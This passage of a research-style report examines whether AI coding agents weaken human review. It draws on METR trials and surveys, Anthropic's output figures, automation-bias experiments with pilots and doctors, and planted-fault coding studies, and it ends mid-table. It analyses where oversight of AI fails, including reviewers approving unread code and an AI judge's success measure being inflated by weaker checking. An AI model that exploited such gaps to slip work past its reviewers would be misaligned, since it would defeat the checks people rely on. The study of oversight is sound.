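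Merging also involved very little independent checking. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that the authors had merged 95% themselves and that 90% had no approval from anyone else. Many of these developers worked in their own repositories, where they may have had no colleague to ask for a review. A merge in this setting shows that the author considered the work finished. In METR's first trial, by contrast, another developer typically reviewed each pull request.

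Unplanned events also occasionally provide a comparison group without AI. When Italy banned ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared developers there with developers in other European countries. Hua reports that they found no change in the overall output of experienced developers. However, the ban removed access to a chatbot, whereas developers now rely on agents.

### Measuring speed and oversight together

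METR's first trial remains the clearest demonstration that professionals can misjudge AI's effect on their own speed, because it recorded both how they thought AI affected their speed and how long they took with and without it. It can't show how large the error is with current agents. A developer who believes an agent has made her three times as fast might be only twice as fast, or she might be right. METR's follow-up doesn't resolve this, because it gives no average for the speedup participants believed they had, though some reported very high ones, and its estimates of the actual speedup are unreliable.

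In principle, the same design could measure oversight. Because these trials randomly assign which tasks a developer does with AI, researchers could wait a few months and count the defects that got past checking in each group. Reviewers who didn't know which tasks had involved AI could look for defects that nobody had reported. A higher defect rate in the AI group would show that AI had made the final product worse, but not whether the cause was weaker checking or code that was harder to check. Planting known defects in the code would help distinguish between these causes.

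The main obstacle is the number of tasks required. Suppose 10% of tasks done by hand lead to an escaped defect and AI raises this to 15%. A trial the size of METR's first one would then have about 11 defective tasks out of 110 without AI and 20 out of 136 with it, a difference chance could easily produce. For an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of this size, researchers would need nearly 700 tasks in each group. That is far more than METR collected in its follow-up, and developers would have to do half of the tasks by hand.

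Even a trial that large could miss a slow decline. METR's developers switched between working with and without AI, sometimes from one task to the next. Writing code by hand every few hours may keep a person familiar with the project and alert to mistakes, so the trial might interrupt the habit that researchers want to observe. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI for several months would allow habits to form. METR has considered assigning developers this way, but it expects more of them to refuse and real effects to be harder to detect.

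## What workers and companies report about their gains

Many developers now refuse to work without AI, so it is far easier to ask people how much it helps them than to time them with and without it. Surveys can also include people who would never join a trial. But their answers can be wrong. The developers in METR's 2025 trial would have reported a gain even though AI had slowed them down. Newer surveys use more careful questions meant to reduce this problem, and Anthropic has published figures on output that don't depend on workers' impressions.

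### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. The median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Participants gave lower estimates of how much more *value* they produced, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times.

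METR asked participants about value in three similar ways. In one question, they estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. In another, they imagined their team replacing them with copies of themselves who had no AI, and said how many copies it would have to hire. In the third, they gave a fraction that METR intended to be roughly one divided by the number of months, so someone who would have needed two months should have answered one half. The answers to the months and fraction questions did not match well. The median gain in value could be 40% or 100%, depending on which of the three questions participants were answering.

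METR had expected the answers about speed to be higher than the answers about value because of task substitution. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's tasks would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic can honestly report working 3.9 times as fast. But if hardly anyone needed the website, the week was worth little more than an ordinary one. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

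METR also doubted the size of the reported gains. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't fit its sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value.

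METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected for it. Their work may also suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that explanation is right, telling people about the error helps to correct it. The short experiments by Yu and colleagues gave little reason to expect that experience alone would do so.

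The sample may also be skewed toward heavy AI users. METR found participants on GitHub, in academic directories, on X and through its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Half of the participants regularly used Claude Code. Heavier users reported larger gains, so if they were also more willing to finish a long survey about AI, the medians are too high for technical workers in general.

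METR removed only ten people for giving badly inconsistent or careless answers, but people can report a mistaken belief consistently. Looking back, participants said that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.3 times in March 2025. The developers in the 2025 trial mistakenly believed something similar at about that time.

One way to test such beliefs is to ask how much pay people would give up to keep using AI. The median participant said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep it for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because it had an AI model guess the salaries and partly because some people offered more than they earned. An employee's willingness to pay is also a poor guide to what AI is worth to the employer, who gets most of the value. And someone might pay a good deal just to avoid tedious work.

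METR asked participants how they review AI's work and what they let AI do unsupervised, but it has yet to analyze the answers. These may be the most useful answers for understanding oversight, because comparing them with the reported gains could show whether the people who feel fastest also say they check least.

### Anthropic's code and its staff's estimates

Anthropic gives two different baselines for its claim that its engineers now merge eight times as much code. Its introduction compares 2026 with 2021 to 2025, while its main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Kwa, the METR researcher who analyzed the figure, uses 2021 to 2024, which is nearly equivalent to using 2024 alone because code per engineer stayed flat over those four years. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, because output rose that year and had reached 2.5 times the old level by the end of it. An eightfold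 rise over that higher baseline would mean a more than eightfold rise since 2024. The main text's version seems safer to use.

Anthropic describes this as the output of the "typical engineer", but Kwa points out that it is a mean, not a median. A few very prolific people can raise the mean far above the median. If nine out of ten engineers tripled their output and the tenth produced 53 times as much as before, the mean would be eight times as much as before, while the median would be only three times as much.

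Because the figure is per person, hiring more engineers doesn't reduce how much each one has to review. If colleagues review one another's code, each now has eight times as much to read. The developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues spent about three hours a week on review, and at the same pace, eight times as much code would take them 24 hours. Anthropic's staff almost certainly read each line less closely than they did in 2024, or leave some lines unread. Some of that may be justified, since the company also has an automated reviewer and much better models.

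Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on even without AI, which should have excluded much of the effect of task substitution. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, however the question is worded. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold, and cites METR's research on overestimation as one reason.

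Anthropic also measures how often its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude, which bears more directly on oversight. They have done so less and less over the past year. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic treats this as evidence that Claude's code works, and such a large improvement is hard to explain unless the model got much better.

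But a separate Claude model judges which sessions succeeded, and a success is a session in which the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. An engineer who stops reading the code will make fewer corrections, so weaker checking would raise the success rate unless the judge detects the faults that the engineer missed. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by having someone carefully re-examine a random sample of each month's "successful" sessions.

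At least one employee has noticed some loss of understanding. On days when everything breaks, this person wrote, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." One remark doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests that people may notice how little they have been following the work only when something goes wrong.

### From lines of code to research output

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa estimated the overall gain with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

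research output = (code)^b × (everything else)^(1 − b)

Here b is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and "everything else" includes thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with any of that, so its quantity stays the same. Dividing the output with AI by the output without it then cancels the last term and leaves:

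gain = M^b

M is the increase in code. Kwa sets b at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable. When M is 8, the gain is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This formula depends on an assumption about how well extra code can substitute for other work, and Kwa tried others. If code is of little use without the rest of the research, people will shift their time away from coding, so they must have coded about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much, and the gain is 2.75. If code can replace most other work, they will spend nearly all their time on it and need to code only about four times as fast, for a gain of 3.07. The results are close partly because of a mathematical coincidence when M is near 7.4.

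The choice of b and how much of the new code counts both matter far more. Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary b. The table applies his simple formula to three values of each.

| How much of the new code counts | M | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 8 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code is nearly worthless | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

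The figure of 1.83 comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which developers wrote more lines when they could use AI. Kwa calls this estimate sketchy because it rests on ten developers and has an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. He also gives a good reason to think that wordiness explains only part of the increase at Anthropic. AI was already writing most of the company's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, so a switch from people to wordier AI can't account for much of the later growth, to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

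Kwa mentions that code could get wordier because researchers may no longer have time to read it. In that case, poor oversight would itself inflate the measure of productivity. A reviewer who skims a 400-line change will approve all of it, when a careful reading might have shown that 150 lines would do.

The second correction is for code that people would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Such code might be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush doubts the overall conclusion for this reason. Rush argues that if AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. This roughly matches the last row of the table, where the gain is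 1.6 if b is 0.5.

Kwa's third correction is for the formula's assumption that researchers divide their time so as to make the most progress. They may spend too much of it directing agents, which can be fun. Review seems especially likely to suffer, because few people enjoy it. If researchers got a fifth less done in the rest of their job, including review, the simple estimate would fall from 2.8 to 2.5. The count of merged lines would not fall and might well rise.

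After weighing these points, Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5, which allows for the fact that AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. In one version of his model, researchers write low-stakes code about 23 times as fast as before and high-stakes code less than three times as fast. They also move time from low-stakes to high-stakes code, and the model's equations imply that they produce about four times as much high-stakes code as before, which someone still has to check closely.

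### A measured acceleration at Anthropic

Kwa's estimate dates from mid-2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, provides stronger evidence that the gains are real. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

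Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on an index of benchmark scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration.

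Other ways of analyzing the scores give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. But METR saw that evidence and based its conclusion partly on it. The measure is also less open to wishful thinking than a survey, because it depends on models' scores rather than on how fast employees feel.

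For the pace of AI progress to double, researchers would have to work more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the second part has accelerated, it must have more than doubled to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster doesn't bring a proportional increase in discoveries. And as they use up the easy ideas, each new one takes more work.

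Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, estimates a speedup of very roughly ten times, and Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. The agreement doesn't confirm either number, because small changes in assumptions greatly change Cotra's estimate. Kwa, using a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, calculated that researchers would need to be only about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research and development. The two calculations define the doubling slightly differently, but their results are far enough apart that staff could easily be overestimating their speed, even if they have sped up a great deal.

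At Anthropic, at least, the gains from AI now seem to be large and real. A trial in which AI slowed people down had made it reasonable to worry that people were imagining their speedup, and that their confidence in their checking was therefore suspect too. That argument is no longer enough, and the more pressing possibility is that part of the gain comes from people checking less. METR's published figures can't settle this, because they don't separate the time AI saves on writing code from the time people save by not reading it.

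Anthropic's models would presumably not be improving so fast if unread code were full of faults that spoiled training runs. But benchmark scores reveal only the faults that lower them. A fault in a safety test that lets a model pass when it should fail, for example, would leave the scores unchanged and might even speed up the next release.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that human code review had become a bottleneck. Yet Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Automated reviewers may have taken over much of the work, slow review may delay products more than research, or people may have stopped reviewing some of the code. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so the public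 can't tell which explanation is right.

### How measures of feeling and measures of work compare

Anthropic's staff use AI unusually heavily, and their models are unusually good. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) covers developers more generally, reviewing 45 papers on AI coding assistants. For the 27 papers explicitly about productivity, the review sorted each result by whether it favored AI and whether it came from people's perceptions or from an objective measure, such as time or the number of changes.

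| Kind of measure | Results | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 90 | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% |
| Objective | 77 | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% |

The perceived results are better, as one would expect if people overestimate the benefits. The difference is statistically significant in a simple test, but Wittig and colleagues call the test exploratory because many results came from the same papers and so were not independent. They also recorded only the direction of each result, so the table can't show how much people overestimate.

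Some of the gap may come from how researchers word their questions. Wittig and colleagues give the example of asking people to agree or disagree that AI has improved their productivity. Someone who disagrees might mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse, so such a survey can easily miss a slowdown that timing the work would detect. It may also matter when the studies took place. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys took place in 2025 or later, when the tools were better. Surveys could then look more favorable even if everyone reported accurately.

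When the papers reported developers' opinions of the AI itself, mainly of its accuracy, five of the eight results were negative. Developers often feel that a tool makes them more productive while complaining that it invents things or writes incorrect code. This goes against the idea that feeling fast blinds people to faults, although developers who know that a tool makes mistakes may still fail to catch them.

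### Scientists who feel more productive

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether people who feel more productive also check less. The survey, conducted in the summer of 2025, covered 868 scientists who write programs for their research. Most scientists have little training in programming, and many research groups have no routine for testing or reviewing code. A small mistake in an analysis can change a published result without any visible failure.

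Participants who used AI rated their agreement with nine statements about how it had affected their programming. They also reported how often they used standard safeguards: automated tests, code review and version control, which keeps a record of every change. Those who used fewer safeguards felt more productive with AI, as did those with less programming experience. The interaction between the two factors suggests that safeguards may partly make up for inexperience.

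The best predictor of feeling productive was how many lines of AI-written code a person typically accepted at once. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientists may be judging their productivity by how much code they generate rather than by whether they have validated it. An earlier study of GitHub Copilot they cite similarly found, using activity logs, that developers who accepted the tool's suggestions more often felt more productive.

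One would expect this pattern if skipping checks makes people feel faster, but there are other explanations. One of the nine statements was about producing more lines of code with the tool. People who accept large blocks of code will tend to agree with it, so the survey partly compares the amount of code with itself. Beginners may also benefit more from AI. And scientists who test everything may feel less of a speedup because testing takes time. In that case they have judged their speed correctly, and the others are faster partly because they skip the tests.

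O'Brien and colleagues surveyed each person once, so they can't tell whether anyone started checking less after adopting AI. A scientist who has never written a test would report few safeguards even if AI had changed nothing. The researchers also didn't examine anyone's code. Some experienced scientists check results without formal tests, for example by comparing a program's output with what they know about the physical system. The survey gives a reason to worry about inexperienced programmers who accept a lot of code and have no routine for checking it. It doesn't show that their sense of productivity caused the lack of checking, or that their results are wrong.

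### What a survey could reveal about checking

Surveys are good for finding out what people believe, which is sometimes what matters. A company that wants to know whether its engineers feel confident about code they haven't read has to ask them. METR recommends defining the gain carefully, measuring value instead of speed, and prioritizing the answers of managers or productivity researchers over those of individual employees. It also wants to survey the same participants again, which would show whether the gain they report in March 2027 matches the 2.5 times they predicted.

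Survey answers are not a good basis for a claim about safety, and METR has criticized Anthropic for relying on such answers in a risk report. Asking managers might produce better estimates of value, but it would help less with judging oversight, because a manager can see that an engineer approved a change but not whether the engineer read it.

It might help to ask workers more specific questions, such as how many of their last ten approved changes they read in full, when they last found a serious fault in an agent's work, and whether they could explain a particular change without opening it. The company could then compare their answers with its logs. Someone who reports reading ten changes in full but approved each within a minute of opening it is probably mistaken about at least some of them. By repeating the questions every few months, the company could see whether workers still think their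 oversight is good while the checking recorded in the logs declines.

Even honest and precise answers wouldn't show whether oversight is effective, because people can't report the faults they missed. An engineer who has found nothing wrong for six months may be working with an excellent agent or may have stopped checking its work carefully, and would give the same answer in either case.

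## Experiments with pilots, doctors and other supervisors of automation

In an experiment, researchers can make a machine fail on purpose and see whether people notice, which they can't do in a survey. Psychologists were doing this with flight simulators by the early 1990s, and their results are the main reason to expect that people will check a reliable AI too little.

### Flight simulators with imperfect assistants

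Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in other systems. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

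After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures, but only when they also had an aircraft to fly. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. A developer who starts an agent and then answers email, or starts a second agent, is in a similar position to the people who had to monitor and fly at once.

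This experiment varied the kind of automation people had, but everyone had some. *Automation*, the final report to NASA by Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes an experiment to find out whether people would miss the same events without any. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. It was silent for six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

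| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is the total minus the other rows.) Of the six events for which the aid was silent, students working without it missed 3% and students working with it missed 41%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two times in three, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the mistake. The aid still helped overall, because it added about 11 correct responses where it was right and removed about six where it wasn't. An employer who looked only at the bottom row would see an improvement and have no reason to suspect that people had become so bad at catching the aid's mistakes.

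The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who believed more strongly that it made them more accurate tended to make more errors, as did those who felt it let them hand over responsibility (correlations of 0.44 to 0.66). This is the closest evidence from the older experiments that feeling helped goes with worse oversight. It is only a correlation among 39 people, who answered after they had finished. The belief may have made them careless, or people who relied on the aid for other reasons may have come to think well of it.

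### Partners, warnings and accountability

Adding a second person did not detectably improve monitoring in an experiment published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Skitka and colleagues used a similar simulator to compare 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. The participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events for which the aid was silent, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, which is 0.6 of the six events.

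The design put the pairs at some disadvantage, because the co-pilot also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve, but reviewers at work are usually busy too. The result suggests that when an author and a reviewer both check an AI's code, multiplying their miss rates is not a safe way to estimate how often both miss an error, since both may be relying on the same machine and on each other.

Skitka and colleagues also tried three kinds of instruction. They told one group that it *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that it *must*. They explained to a third how to avoid the two typical errors, missing what the aid misses and following it when it is wrong. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

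Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen reminder made a detectable difference. Teaching people about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not help them notice events the aid did not flag. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while noticing an unflagged event requires them to remember to look.

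Making people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. In an experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants made fewer errors with automation when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, though, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and perform better. A company therefore can't assume that requiring a reviewer's name on every approval will create the feeling of responsibility these pilots described.

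Parasuraman and Manzey's review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explains both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks can give more attention to one only by taking it from another. A machine that usually works seems the safest thing to neglect, so people shift their attention to tasks that would visibly suffer without it. Usually nothing goes wrong, which makes neglecting the machine seem reasonable the next time.

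They concluded that experts are affected as well as beginners, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. In Skitka's study, however, a short explanation cut one type of error by about a third, though participants who had heard it still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

People can also oversee a machine less well when correcting it takes more effort. *Bias in the Loop* tested how people evaluate AI suggestions, and required some participants to type in the right value when they flagged an error. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it.

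### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

A person who notices a failure also has to know what to do about it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation takes away the practice through which people learn this. She was writing mainly about operators of chemical plants and similar processes, whose remaining jobs after automation are to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

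Taking over from the machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but one who has spent years watching a screen may overshoot and have to correct repeatedly. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing, and those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who takes over suddenly has no time to do so, and probably faces an unusual situation that requires more skill than ordinary operation, because the machine has just failed to handle it.

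Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites older research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can record numbers without noticing what they are. Ticking a box to confirm a code review presumably has the same problem. If a company installed a computer because it decides better and faster than people, a person can't check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge says the operator, who can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, has been given "an impossible task."

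She also worried that the first generation of automated plants relied on people who had learned their skills by running the process by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. Similarly, many engineers who now supervise coding agents learned to program before agents existed, so studies of them may make human review look better than it will be in ten years.

Bainbridge supported her argument with examples but did not measure how fast skills decay. A later reassessment, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found the same problems in newer systems, but it relied on published cases, which could not show how common the problems were.

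### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Recent research on colonoscopy comes closer to measuring the loss. Doctors use this examination to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were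 experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The doctors could see that the AI was off, so they were not simply leaving the search to it. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that overreliance on AI was partly responsible. Doctors who get used to waiting for a marker may search the screen less actively, even when the AI is off.

However, the comparison was not randomized, and patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the effect, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some distortion probably remains. Zhou also notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025)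 also cautioned against blaming AI alone.

Workload is a plausible alternative explanation. The total number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the AI's arrival to 1,382 after it, even though the second figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each clinic. If the same doctors were doing about 75% more examinations, they may have been hurried or tired. The cause would then be dilution, and their underlying skill might be unchanged.

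A newer study found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
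|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude a drop as large as the Polish one on this measure, but the measure omits small polyps, which could be the ones the Polish doctors were missing.

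Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. AI may weaken doctors' search habits only while they keep using it. If so, the habits would recover in a hospital that gives up AI, but would still be weak when a system in regular use breaks down.

The evidence for lasting deskilling in medicine is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

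The Polish result also suggests that studies may overstate how much AI helps. If using AI on some days makes doctors worse on days without it, comparing their work with and without it will exaggerate its benefit. Trials of programming speed could have the same problem, because a developer who has grown used to agents may write code by hand more slowly than in 2023. Part of the measured speedup would then come from lost practice.

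### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The colonoscopy studies measured what doctors find without AI, whereas supervising an AI depends on whether doctors catch its mistakes while using it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 images in the main set. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. The images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder, which would account for some of the drop in accuracy.

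Qazi, Ali and colleagues avoided that problem in a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan the same six written cases, along with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given sound advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors had no effect on the other three cases, the difference on the cases with errors would be about 28 points.

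All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its output critically, and they were free to ignore the advice. However, both groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether doctors with faulty advice do worse than doctors with none. The AI also erred in half of its cases, which is far worse than one a hospital would normally use. Doctors might have caught more errors if they had expected so many, or fewer if errors had been so rare that they stopped looking.

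### A mammography trial in which less reading did no harm

The MASAI trial in Sweden is the best evidence that people can check much less without allowing more harm. Two radiologists normally read each set of breast screening images there. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI first scored the images for risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read only the images with the highest score, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

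Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the group without AI, yet found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. In 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the AI procedure did not miss substantially more cancers.

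Interval cancers are roughly the medical equivalent of escaped defects in software, although some begin to grow only after the screening. Software studies usually count comments, approvals or review time rather than these defects. The MASAI researchers waited for interval cancers to appear and had a randomized comparison group to show how many to expect. If they had measured only the radiologists' work, the 44% fall in readings could easily have looked like a collapse in oversight.

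The radiologists read less because the researchers had decided in advance which images would get less attention, concentrating the second readings where cancer was most likely. The trial also measured how well people and AI did together, so individual radiologists could have become worse at spotting what the AI missed while the combined result improved, as happened with Skitka's students. A hospital may reasonably care only about the combined result, but a safety case that uses people as a check on an AI needs evidence of how well they do when the AI is wrong.

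### How far the results apply to code

Developers reviewing an agent's work are in a similar position to the people in these experiments, because the machine is usually right, they have other tasks to attend to, and most skipped checks have no visible consequence. Repeat reviewers become more willing to approve agents' changes, which is consistent with less careful checking but also with improvement in the agents.

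Checking code takes far more effort than the checks in the simulators. The students in Skitka's experiment had gauges that were always right and took a moment to read, yet they followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. A code reviewer has no such gauge, since even code that passes its tests can be faulty. People who skip such quick checks will plausibly skip more of the ones that take half an hour. But a code reviewer can work at her own pace. The simulator's gauges returned to normal after ten seconds, and then it was too late to respond. A reviewer who loses concentration can reread the function later, so lapses of attention may do less damage in code review than in a cockpit.

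Reviewing code is also a much more open task than checking images for cancer or looking for growths during a colonoscopy, because code can be wrong in countless ways. Many faults are visible only to someone who knows what the program was supposed to do. The billing function that ignores refunds, for example, looks normal. Practice at finding one kind of fault may help little with the next, and a reviewer who has lost touch with the project may not recognize a fault even when looking straight at it. Bainbridge's argument about lost knowledge seems to apply to code at least as strongly as the experiments on attention do.

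For these reasons, the percentages from the simulators and hospitals are poor predictions of how many faults code reviewers miss. A software company also cannot assume that it could cut review by 44% as safely as the Swedish researchers cut readings. Their AI looked for a single, well-defined disease, and doctors eventually learned which women had it. An AI that sorts code changes by risk has to account for many kinds of fault, including some that nobody has thought to look for, and nobody will ever find out whether it was right about many of the changes it rates as safe.

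## Experiments on whether people catch errors in AI-written code

Unlike pilots watching gauges, programmers who check an AI's code can take their time and test whatever they like, which might help them catch more errors. Researchers have planted faults in code to see whether programmers find them. In the most detailed of these experiments, by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed most of the hard-to-see faults and were usually confident that their code was right.

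### A coding agent with planted faults

All 36 participants knew at least basic Python. Each did six short tasks. For each one, they read a list of requirements, asked the agent to write one function, and decided when to submit it. They could submit the code only after it passed some automatic checks. Participants couldn't see what the checks tested, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

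The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect but passed the checks. In the remaining two, it had an obvious fault, such as returning nothing, and the checks failed with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had turned out, then did a second round of three.

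They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. Some defects were much harder to catch than others:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average time | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
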